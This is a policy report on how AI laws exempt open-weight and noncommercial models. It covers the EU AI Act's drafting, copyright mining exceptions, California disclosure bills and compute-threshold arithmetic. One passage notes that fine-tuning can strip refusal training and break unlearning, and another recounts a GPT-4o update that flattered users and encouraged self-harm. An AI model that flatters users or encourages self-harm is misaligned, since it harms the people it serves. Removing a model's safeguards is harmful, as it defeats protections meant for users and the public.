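# Exemptions for open and noncommercial models in AI laws

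## What open and noncommercial models are, and what an exemption can lift

AI laws place duties on the people and companies that develop AI models. A developer may have to document a model, assess its risks, report accidents, label its output or withdraw it on a regulator's order. Many of these laws also contain exemptions, or carve-outs, which are clauses that free some models, developers or uses from all or part of the law. Since 2019, lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and China have written and argued over exemptions for developers who publish their models for anyone to download and for those who work for research and not for profit. The two groups overlap.

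In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter supporting downloadable models, arguing that they widen access, strengthen competition and give users more control (Slater, 2026, *Supporting Openness & Safety*). Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, acknowledge these benefits but stress that anyone can alter a published model, use it without oversight and pass it on, and that nobody can reverse its spread. Both arguments rest on the fact that the developer gives up control of the model.

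### From hosted service to open-source release

A trained AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model turns its inputs into useful outputs, so they hold what the model has learned, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, explains. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, provided they also have a few smaller components. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists these as the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units a model reads), a description of the model's architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input.

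Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the ways of releasing a model along a range from closed to open, and later writers have mostly kept the idea. At the closed end, the company keeps the weights on its own servers. Users type into a chat page or have their programs send requests through an application programming interface (API), and they receive only the output. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples) without handing over the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as its example.

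More open forms of release let people outside the developer's organisation download the weights. A developer may limit downloads to approved users, or offer the weights to everyone under a noncommercial licence, which allows use only for research or other purposes that earn no money. It may also permit commercial use but forbid particular applications, or release weights, data and code with no restrictions on use. An open-weight model is any model whose weights anyone may download, whatever uses its licence allows. Llama 4, from Meta, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are examples.

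An open-source model has to meet a stricter test, because its licence must let anyone use, study, modify and share it. People disagree about how much else the developer must publish, and each law sets its own test. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, also requires the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Few well-known models meet these requirements. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) list Llama, Mixtral and Granite among those that fail, although anyone can download their weights.

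### Open is one property, noncommercial another

Openness concerns who can get the weights and what they may do with them. "Noncommercial" can describe either a licence that forbids users to earn money with the model or a developer who earns nothing from it. A company can publish weights under a noncommercial licence and also sell commercial licences, in which case the model is open-weight but still part of a business. A university laboratory can train a model for a single study and never release it, so the model earns nothing but is closed.

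A law can therefore favour one property and not the other. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, lifts some duties from developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence. A noncommercial licence does not qualify because it restricts how the model can be used. The Act also excludes models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, whether or not anyone can download them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, combines the two properties, since according to Slater it largely excludes free and open-source software that is supplied outside commercial activity.

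### Which duties survive publication

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) identifies the public release of a model's weights as the critical boundary. Until then, the developer can update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the model down. Afterwards, copies run on other people's machines. This change greatly affects some legal duties but has little effect on others.

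Developers can meet documentation requirements without controlling copies of their models. *Article 53* of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks and that others can build into many products) to document how they trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and to give this documentation to regulators on request. They must also provide information to companies that want to build on the model. The only limit is that the documentation describes the model as its developer released it, and a derivative model, a copy that someone may have trained further, can behave differently.

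Risk assessment remains possible too, but it has to happen earlier and cover more. The developer of a hosted model can test the system as customers will use it, with filters and monitoring in place. That test is too lenient for an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argues that assessors must consider the most a well-resourced outsider could get out of the weights by further training. OpenAI ran such a test on its gpt-oss models, which it released in August 2025. It fine-tuned them for harmful purposes and reported that the resulting models stayed below its thresholds for high capability.

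A developer can repeat the assessment after release but mostly cannot act on a bad result. Programs that screen prompts and answers sit outside the model, and Casper and colleagues call them trivial for users to disable. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, but further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo it. Tse and colleagues also cite work in which researchers broke leading "unlearning" methods, meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data appears to be much more durable, but a developer has to do that before there are any weights to publish.

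A duty to report known incidents is feasible for an open-weight developer, but a duty to detect them mostly is not. The AI Act places the reporting duty on developers of systemic-risk models, its strictest class. *Article 55*, on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, requires them to keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay. An open-weight developer cannot see who runs downloaded copies of its model or for what purpose, so it will learn of few incidents involving them. Tse and colleagues suggest substitutes: watching for abuse of similar hosted models, inspecting altered versions that people upload to public sites, and sharing warnings among companies. These catch only some kinds of misuse.

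Labelling rules face a similar problem. Some laws require a latent disclosure, which is machine-readable information embedded in generated content that identifies the system that made it. A company that hosts its model can add the mark to every output before the user receives it. Someone running the weights at home can skip that step, and if the developer has built the mark into the weights, further training or direct editing can remove it. The developer can therefore comply with a rule about what it ships, but it cannot guarantee what every copy produces.

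A shutdown requirement is the hardest to apply to open models. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a hosted model, this is an ordinary business decision. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot, and went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting platform Hugging Face. OpenAI could not take a comparable step with that model.

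Developers cannot shut down or force an update to copies of weights that others have downloaded, because weights are data, and a copy works exactly as well as the original and runs without any connection to the developer. Hosting platforms, the websites from which people download weights, can delete their own copies. Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier for casual misusers, but it does not affect copies on private disks or other sites. Open-source licences add a legal obstacle to withdrawing a model, since, as Slater notes of software, the permission generally persists for everyone who has already downloaded it. Some researchers are working on encryption that would let weights run only with an authorised key, but according to Tse and colleagues nobody has demonstrated it at the scale of leading models.

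A developer can delay publishing a model's weights. In 2026, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access and opened an API. It published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

Slater argues from facts like these that duties should follow an actor's real knowledge and control. That is a good argument against requiring anyone to recall a published model or monitor strangers' computers, but it doesn't support lifting duties to document or test a model before release, since the developer fully controls both. Tse and colleagues conclude from the same loss of control that a capability that would be tolerable in a hosted model may be too dangerous to publish, because nobody can correct a mistake later. The two positions are compatible, since a legislature could drop the duties that publication makes impossible and tighten the ones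 that apply before it.

The AI Act's open-source exemption lifts documentation duties that open developers are able to meet, so it follows neither line of thought. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, gives as one reason that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage has already been transparent. This reason treats the duty as redundant rather than impossible to meet. It holds only as far as the developer publishes what the duty would have required, and weights do not contain a record of how the developer tested them.

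### Three ways to write an exemption

A scope exemption puts a model or activity entirely outside the law. A hypothetical clause might read: "This Act does not apply to any model whose weights the public may download free of charge." The regulator then could not use the Act even to question the developer about such a model. A definition can also create a scope exemption. Slater describes a revised California bill on age checks in operating systems, under which an "operating system provider" does not include anyone who distributes the software under terms that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. This definition excludes open-source projects, so the bill does not need a separate exemption for them.

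A duty exemption lifts named duties and leaves the rest in force, as in this hypothetical clause: "A developer of an open-source model need not prepare the documentation that section 5 requires." Article 53 of the AI Act exempts open-source developers from the two documentation duties described above, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, whose developers must meet all the duties even if they publish the weights.

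A threshold exclusion exempts models below a set size, whether they are hosted or downloadable. For example, a clause might read, "This Act applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations." The threshold can instead be based on cost, revenue or number of users. Such an exclusion can matter more to open developers than any explicit exemption for open models if most of their models fall below the threshold.

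### Estimating training compute

The most common measure of size in these laws is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that went into training the model. The usual estimate for large language models is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the weights) and D the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. The six comes from counting. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs roughly twice as much, another four.

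Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists the same figure for Meta's Llama-3-70B. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the result is

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Two training-compute thresholds recur in the rules. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to its systemic-risk class, and the US executive order of October 2023 used a threshold of 10^26. The smaller model's training compute is 63% of the European threshold. The larger model's is 3.6 times the European threshold and about a third of the American one. If both were open-source, the AI Act's duty exemption would cover the smaller model but presumptively not the larger one.

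More training data can push a model over a compute threshold, just as more parameters can. The 70-billion-parameter model would reach 10^25 FLOP at about 24 trillion tokens, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, records 36 trillion for several small models in Alibaba's Qwen3 series. Architecture matters even more. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on any one token, and by convention only those active parameters count toward training compute. *UberWeb* includes one such model, Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. On 17 trillion tokens, that comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the European threshold. Counting all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10^25, well above it.

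Developers calculate this total themselves. The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement, including one that multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a model of that name, uses both approaches and arrives at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the threshold. Compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, partly because the total leaves out some of what makes a model capable. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a new model to imitate a stronger one, and the Commission does not require the developer to count the compute that went into the stronger model.

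Training compute also determines who is responsible for a derivative model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a downstream developer (someone who modifies another developer's model or builds on it) generally takes on the duties of a model's provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or five trillion tokens of further training. The Commission expects few modifications to reach that threshold at present. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so a person who does it and uploads the result will not normally become a provider under this test.

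## Research exceptions in copyright law, 2019 to 2026

The EU adopted its first exemptions relevant to AI training in 2019, as exceptions to copyright. Whether they apply depends on who copies a work and why, regardless of the resulting model's size or whether its developer publishes the weights. Developers need these exceptions because training begins with downloading texts or images, and under EU law each download is a reproduction that normally requires the owner's permission.

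### Two exceptions for data mining

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/790*, defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. The directive contains two exceptions for such mining. As Margoni and Kretschmer point out in *A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions*, every member state must include both in its national copyright law.

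Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as public libraries, museums and archives, copy works for text and data mining if the purpose is scientific research and they have lawful access. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*, lawful access includes subscriptions and anything freely available online, and researchers may store their copies securely so that others can verify the results. Rights holders cannot opt out of Article 3. White and Bogataj Jančič, in *Articles 3-4*, a guide for the library association LIBER and the advocacy group Communia, say that neither a contract nor a technical lock can take away the right to mine.

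Anyone, including companies, can rely on Article 4 for any purpose. In exchange, rights holders can exclude their works by expressly reserving them "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content online. The law firm Reed Smith (2024) describes this opt-out as a concession made to rights holders at the very last stage of the negotiations. The AI Act requires even open-source developers to have a copyright policy that respects the opt-out.

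| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Lawful access needed | Yes | Yes |
| Owner can opt out | No | Yes |
| Storage of copies | Securely, for research, including verification | As long as the mining requires |

Article 3 is therefore most useful where owners have opted out. A company needs a licence to copy material from a website with a valid opt-out, but a university does not.

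Much therefore depends on the directive's definition of a research organisation, which covers universities, research institutes and any other body whose primary goal is scientific research, or education that includes such research. The body must also be not-for-profit, reinvest all its profits in its research, or pursue a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A company with decisive influence over the body may not have preferential access to its results. The definition covers only institutions, so an unaffiliated researcher falls outside it even if the work earns nothing. The directive's preamble expressly lets research organisations work in public-private partnerships and use a private partner's tools for the mining.

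### Kneschke v LAION

The leading case on these rules concerns LAION, a Hamburg nonprofit that publishes free datasets for training AI. *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), published by the picture-industry association CEPIC, gives the German Federal Court of Justice's account of the facts in English. LAION started with an existing American dataset of image addresses and descriptions. It downloaded each image, used software to check whether the description matched, and discarded the pairs that matched poorly. For the rest, it recorded the address, description, and other metadata. The finished dataset lists 5.85 billion image-text pairs but contains no images.

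LAION's downloads in the second half of 2021 included a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website, which prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". In April 2023 Kneschke found "heaps" of his pictures in a LAION dataset and asked for their removal, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). LAION answered that it kept only links. Kneschke then sued for an injunction over the copy LAION had made during its analysis.

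According to the law firm Freshfields, LAION offered three defences: temporary reproduction, data mining and the photographer's implied consent. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court accepted the data mining defence and dismissed the suit under section 60d of the German Copyright Act, the national version of Article 3. The court also suggested, without having to decide the point, that a reservation in ordinary prose might count as machine-readable, which would have prevented LAION from relying on the general exception. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog, calls this the first German decision to address the scope of the opt-out for AI training.

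In December 2025 the appeal court again ruled for LAION, but found that both exceptions applied. Under the general exception (section 44b, the German version of Article 4), it reasoned that whether a picture matches its caption is itself information, so checking the match was data mining regardless of how the dataset was later used. It disagreed with the lower court about the agency's notice, finding that Kneschke had not shown that software could read a plain-language reservation in 2021. Language models can now read such sentences easily, so a court considering a download from 2026 might treat the same notice as a valid opt-out.

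If it did, only the research exception would protect a body like LAION. The appeal court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, held that LAION qualified as a research organisation and that building the dataset was applied research, because the process was methodical, verifiable and aimed at gaining later knowledge. Companies can use the dataset too, and PetaPixel reports that major technology companies trained image generators on LAION's data. The judges did not think this changed the result. They considered availability to everyone, including commercial providers, inherent in LAION's open-source approach. The court's press release added that no private company had a decisive influence over LAION.

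The case then went to the Federal Court of Justice, which heard it on 3 September 2026. *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report on Unternehmen-Heute, describes the hearing. Kneschke's lawyer said that data mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of mining. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction but left open whether an exception justified it, and said the court might have to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), a news item, gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision.

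### Whether training counts as mining

Neither Hamburg court had to decide whether training a model is also data mining. The dispute was about compiling the dataset, as the law firm Grünecker explains in *AI and Copyright* (2025). Whether training counts as data mining is decisive for a university or nonprofit that trains its own models, and judges have so far disagreed about it.

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled in a case that the music rights society GEMA had brought against OpenAI. According to the headnotes in the Bavarian state's database (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), the court found that section 44b covers copying to prepare training data but not copying during the training itself, because training does more than prepare for an analysis. The database lists an appeal. The reasoning could also hurt research organisations, because their exception, section 60d, uses section 44b's definition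 of mining. If training falls outside that definition, they would seem to lose the exception for training too. In July 2026 the same court prohibited another defendant from copying songs to train a music-generating model, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026).

Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the EU's Court of Justice, took a more permissive view on 3 November 2026 in Like Company v Google, the court's first case on generative AI. Advocates General advise the court before it rules, but their opinions do not bind it. A Hungarian publisher complains that Google's Gemini chatbot used its news articles. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles. He nevertheless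 advised that Article 4 generally permits the use of protected works to train language models. Developers must have lawful access, which rules out plainly illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, according to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026).

This part of the opinion is less firm than the headlines suggest. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional and reserves the right to refine them in later cases. The judges may also decline to answer the training questions. If they adopt this reading, research organisations will also benefit, because Articles 3 and 4 use the same definition of mining.

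### Passing research data to companies

Critics object that the research exception can serve companies that do not qualify for it. A nonprofit uses Article 3, which owners cannot opt out of, to gather material withheld from commercial mining, then publishes the result for a company to download for free. In 2022 the technologist Andy Baio called this pattern "AI data laundering". LAION was a prominent example, since Stability AI had helped pay for the computing behind the dataset and the image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of it. The photographers received no payment, which the appeal court regarded as the legislature's choice, according to heise online's *AI Training*.

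One reply is that the clause on decisive influence, on which the Hamburg court relied, stops a company from using the research exception through a body that it controls and whose results it gets first. But the clause prohibits only preferential access, so a sponsor can still use the data commercially if everyone else gets it on the same day. A sponsor that only wanted the dataset to exist loses little from equal access.

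Article 3 permits copying but not passing the copies on. The German version lets researchers share them only with a limited group for joint research, or with people who check the quality of the work. LAION published links to the pictures, so a company that wants to train on them has to download them again, and it needs its own licence or exception to do so. In practice that means relying on Article 4, which is subject to opt-outs. LAION saved companies the work of finding and filtering billions of captioned pictures, which is worth a lot, but it did not give them a right to use the pictures.

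The same reply fails for trained models. Suppose a university trains a model on reserved works under Article 3, assuming that training counts as mining, and publishes the weights under an open-source licence. A company can then build a product on the model without downloading any of the works. The owners' opt-outs do not apply, because only the university copied the works, and it was allowed to ignore the opt-outs. Owners would have to argue that the weights themselves contain copies. That can be a serious argument where a model has memorised particular works, as in the GEMA case, but it is much harder to make for the millions of works that leave no recognisable trace in the model.

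Europe could close this gap by making researchers publish such datasets and models under noncommercial licences. The datasets and models would then no longer be open-source, and the public as well as companies would lose free reuse. Payment is another possibility. Ostendorff (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Urheberrecht*, examines whether open training datasets fit section 60d and proposes new rules together with compensation. Payment would keep the data available and answer the complaint that photographers bear the cost of a resource that everyone else uses for free.

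### Disclosure laws in California and Congress

The United States has no equivalent of Articles 3 and 4. Developers there rely on fair use, a general defence that courts apply case by case, weighing noncommercial purpose among other factors. American legislators have mostly left fair use unchanged and focused instead on what developers must disclose about their training data.

California's AB 2013, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of their training datasets online. Among other things, the summary must identify the sources or owners of the datasets and indicate whether the datasets include copyrighted material and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, those whose sole purpose is operating aircraft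 in the national airspace, and defence or national security systems available only to federal bodies.

None of these exemptions concerns open or noncommercial models. The duty applies to any system available to the public in California, whether or not users pay, so a nonprofit that gives its model away has to publish the summary. Anyone who substantially modifies another developer's system, including by fine-tuning it, must also publish one. The European Commission's threshold for modifiers is much higher, at a third of the original training compute. A laboratory that never releases its model does not have to publish a summary. The burden on open developers is modest, since the law requires only a summary of datasets, not a list of works.

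AB 412, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025, would have required developers to document each copyrighted work they knew they had used and to give copyright owners a way to ask about their own works. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed the bill. Supporters argued that owners cannot license their work, or sue over its use, if they cannot find out that a developer used it.

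The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed the bill on behalf of small developers. The EFF argued that there is no practical way to check billions of items from the web against copyright registrations, because a given text or picture often cannot be matched to its entry in the records. It predicted that the law would entrench the largest companies, since a company like Google could pay for staff to handle the requests or buy licences in bulk, while a startup of a few people could not. It also thought that California's legislature should wait for the federal courts, which were already deciding how fair use applies to AI training.

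The first of these arguments is sound but limited, and it is weaker because the bill covers only materials that developers knew they had used. It also concerns developers' size rather than their openness, so excluding those below a revenue threshold would answer most of it. But that would also exempt small dataset builders like LAION, whose choices of data end up in the models of much larger companies, and copyright owners would lose the disclosure most useful to them. The Assembly passed AB 412, but it stalled in the Senate in July 2025 and became a two-year bill, which postponed any further vote to 2026.

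In Congress, the TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's relevant records if they believe in good faith that the developer trained a model on their work. If the developer did not comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work. The bill's definition of a developer excludes noncommercial end users, which protects a hobbyist who runs a model at home but not a university that trains one. Unlike AB 2013, the bill places no duty on anyone until an owner asks for records, so an academic laboratory might never receive a subpoena, or might receive more than its staff could answer.

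### The United Kingdom's noncommercial exception

Since 2014, section 29A of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act has allowed anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is noncommercial research. Contracts cannot override this. Because the exception depends on the purpose of the research, an unaffiliated researcher can qualify, unlike under Article 3. Passing the copy to another person without the owner's authorisation infringes copyright, and so does using it for any other purpose. As in the EU, a list of links is not a copy, so the limit on passing on copies does not apply to it.

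The UK government has twice tried to add an exception for commercial text and data mining. In 2022 it proposed an exception for any purpose, with no opt-out, but abandoned it the following year after protests from the creative industries. In December 2024 it opened a consultation in which it preferred a rule resembling Article 4, with an opt-out for owners and transparency duties for developers. Only 3% of online survey respondents supported that option, while 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case. The respondents were not a representative sample of the public, and artists had campaigned hard. In March 2026 the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option, so the 2014 noncommercial exception remained the law.

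## How the EU AI Act's exemptions were drafted, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about particular uses of AI. It banned a few practices and put most of its duties on high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps employers choose staff or banks decide on loans. In the Act, an AI system is a working application like ChatGPT, and a model like GPT-4 is the trained component it runs on. The proposal placed no duties on models as such, so it had no exemption for open-source developers. According to EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a joint paper by six open-source groups, a developer could publish a model freely under this draft, and the rules applied only if someone built it into a high-risk system.

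Over the next three years the negotiators first added duties for general-purpose models and then argued about who should be free of them.

### The Council's drafts, 2021 and 2022

The Commission's draft had one sentence on research, a statement in the preamble that the ban on manipulative systems should not stifle legitimate research that exposed nobody to harm. The first general exemption came from the Council, where member states' governments negotiate. In the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text of 29 November, the Slovenian presidency excluded AI systems developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A new recital (a paragraph of the preamble) gave freedom of science as the reason. The proposed law still covered research aimed at a product, to the extent that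 it led to a system on the market.

The same text exempted general-purpose AI from every requirement. The Commission had classified systems by their intended purpose, and Slovenia's new Article 52a treated general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose.

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed this within months. Its May 2022 draft defined general-purpose systems to include those supplied "in the form of open source software", Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reported. In August the American think tank Brookings (2022) called the regulation of open-source general-purpose AI unusual and harmful. It argued that legal liability would undermine the development of open models, giving large technology companies more power and leaving outside researchers less to study. The employers'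 federation BusinessEurope opposed broad rules for any kind of general-purpose AI. It said the Commission's draft had contained no such rules, and asked for an impact assessment because nobody knew how they would affect open source.

The Council kept the French approach when it adopted its position on 6 December 2022. The position covered general-purpose systems, "including as open source software", whether the developer supplied a finished system or only a pre-trained model. The Council did not specify the duties that would follow. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), a later implementing act (a follow-up rule under the main law) would adapt the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI after a detailed impact assessment. The Council kept the research exemption and also excluded all research and development activity on AI systems.

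### Parliament's open-source clause, June 2023

The European Parliament's position, adopted on 14 June 2023, contained an explicit exemption for open-source AI. According to the joint paper, it exempted open-source components unless the developer supplied them in a commercial transaction, and transactions between very small businesses did not count. The law still covered banned systems, high-risk systems and systems with transparency duties, even if they were free.

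Two further recitals protected the way open-source projects work. One said that developing components collaboratively, or hosting them in an open repository, did not count as placing them on the market. The other said that open-source developers had no obligation to help a company that wanted to build their component into a product.

The last sentence of the exemption narrowed it considerably: "This exemption shall not apply to foundation models as defined in Art 3." Foundation model was Parliament's term for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Hugging Face hosted more than 250,000 models at the time, and the joint paper estimated that several hundred open models met the definition. These included the models that other developers built on. Parliament wrote a separate Article 28b, which set duties for every foundation model, open or closed.

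Parliament also narrowed the research exemption by adding that testing in real-world conditions was not covered.

### What the open-source groups asked for

Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future published a joint paper in summer 2023 with recommendations for the trilogue, the negotiations in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree on a final text. They asked the negotiators to define "AI component", state clearly that publishing components in a public repository creates no duties, support a new AI Office that would consult open-source developers, permit limited real-world testing in research, and set lighter rules for some foundation models.

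The groups objected to Article 28b on practical grounds. It required a quality management system, which they considered the biggest obstacle because it presupposes a finished product and staff who know the law. It called for independent experts, which might mean paying outside auditors even though anyone can already inspect an open model. Developers had to measure the energy used in training, which volunteer projects usually cannot do because they train on someone else's computers. Developers also had to keep documentation for ten years, and the groups asked who would be responsible for it in a volunteer project with no legal entity, as EleutherAI had been for nearly three years.

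Most of these difficulties come from being a volunteer project, not from being open. A large company that publishes weights can hire compliance staff and measure its own electricity use, while a volunteer group would struggle just as much if it kept its weights private. Only the point about auditors depends on openness. Castro similarly argues in *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* that a company developing an open model on its own can comply as easily as one with a closed model, but a project of scattered contributors cannot.

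The groups proposed two tiers of duties. All foundation models on the market would have baseline duties of transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. Heavier duties would apply only to models that companies deployed commercially or that passed a threshold, which the AI Office would set and review. The groups wrote that any successful open-source project needs detailed documentation because new contributors and users depend on it, and they did not ask for open models to be exempt from providing it.

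This proposal is in tension with the request about repositories. If uploading a model does not count as placing it on the market, a developer who only uploads models does not fall under even the baseline tier. The paper does not resolve this, and the negotiators could draw on either the proposal or the request.

### The dispute over foundation models, November 2023

By the autumn the debate had moved from open models to foundation models in general. Parliament and Spain, which then held the Council presidency, favoured tiered rules, with outside audits and adversarial testing for the most capable models. On 10 November the talks deadlocked. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper proposing that the Act set no rules for foundation models.

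Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* describes the three governments' plan. They held that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems, not in the technology. Under a code of conduct, developers would publish data sheets, bias study results and intended uses for their models. Authorities could impose sanctions only after repeated breaches. The plan would have given OpenAI and Google as much relief as open developers.

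Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), a critical commentary, says the governments acted under pressure from the German and French foundation model developers Aleph Alpha and Mistral. It cites no document for this, though both companies stood to gain. It also describes a letter of 28 November in which AI experts warned the German government that a weakened Act would be remembered as a historic failure.

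The main argument against the three governments was that fixing a defect in the model itself takes the least work. If the law doesn't cover the model, thousands of companies and public agencies that build on it each have to find and correct the same defect. The law professor Hacker makes this argument in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), and cites an estimate that compliance would add about 1% to the development cost of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. This is a good argument for regulating foundation models, especially open ones, since more people build on a model that anyone can download.

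### The December compromise

The final negotiations began on 6 December. The next day, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) cited a report by the news site Euractiv that the negotiators had kept the tiers, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and had largely excluded open-source models. The Council and Parliament reached an informal agreement on 9 December.

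A week later, Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) quoted the compromise wording. The provision began "This Regulation shall not apply to AI models" and covered models published under a free and open-source licence with their weights, architecture and usage information. These models still needed a copyright policy and a training-data summary, and the duties for systemic-risk models still applied.

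The December wording said that the Act did not apply to open models, with listed exceptions. A later draft that Castro reprints instead exempts providers of open models from certain obligations, and the adopted Article 53(2) names the two obligations. This changed the default, because a duty that the text does not list now still applies to open developers, whereas under the December wording it would not have. One such duty, in Article 53(3), is to cooperate with the Commission and national authorities.

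Open Future, one of the six groups behind the joint paper, objected to the additional exemption for open models. It considered the two tiers close to what the groups had proposed, and thought that these alone gave open developers enough flexibility. The exemption allowed open models to be less transparent and less well documented than closed ones. Open Future predicted that companies would adopt open licences to avoid basic documentation while violating the spirit of those licences, and it asked the negotiators to limit the exemption to AI systems.

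The prediction about incentives seems overstated. A company that publishes its weights to avoid paperwork gives away something worth far more than the paperwork costs, so the exemption will mostly attract developers who would have published anyway. The complaint about documentation is stronger, because even the code of conduct that France, Germany and Italy wanted, which was meant to be lenient, would have had every developer publish information about its model. The negotiators ignored Open Future's request. According to European Sources Online, Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, the Council approved it on 21 May, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July.

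### Articles 2(6) and 2(8): research

The final Article 2(6), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, excludes an AI system or model, along with its output, if its developer made it specifically for scientific research and development and it enters service for that "sole purpose". Slovenia's 2021 text mentioned only systems. The clause has no condition about profit, so research models from companies and universities can both qualify. It also has no size limit and, unlike the open-source exemption for models, no exception for systemic risk.

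The words "sole purpose" make the research exemption narrow. Under Recital 25, an ordinary AI system, such as a commercial chatbot, is still covered by the Act when a scientist uses it. A model that its developer built partly for research and partly to sell would also be covered.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity from the Act until someone places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. This covers commercial product development as well as science. The exclusion came from the Council's position, and the sentence saying that it does not cover testing in real-world conditions came from Parliament's. The six groups had argued that this sentence would obstruct public demonstrations, which let people without technical resources test a model for faults, but they did not get the change they wanted.

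Neither clause covers what happens when researchers publish a model, which is normal academic practice. Hacker welcomed the research exemption but found its boundaries ambiguous for this reason. Parliament's recital on repositories would have helped, because under it, hosting a component in a repository did not count as placing it on the market. The final preamble states only that making components available through open repositories is not in itself a way of monetising them, which leaves open whether an upload counts as placing a model on the market.

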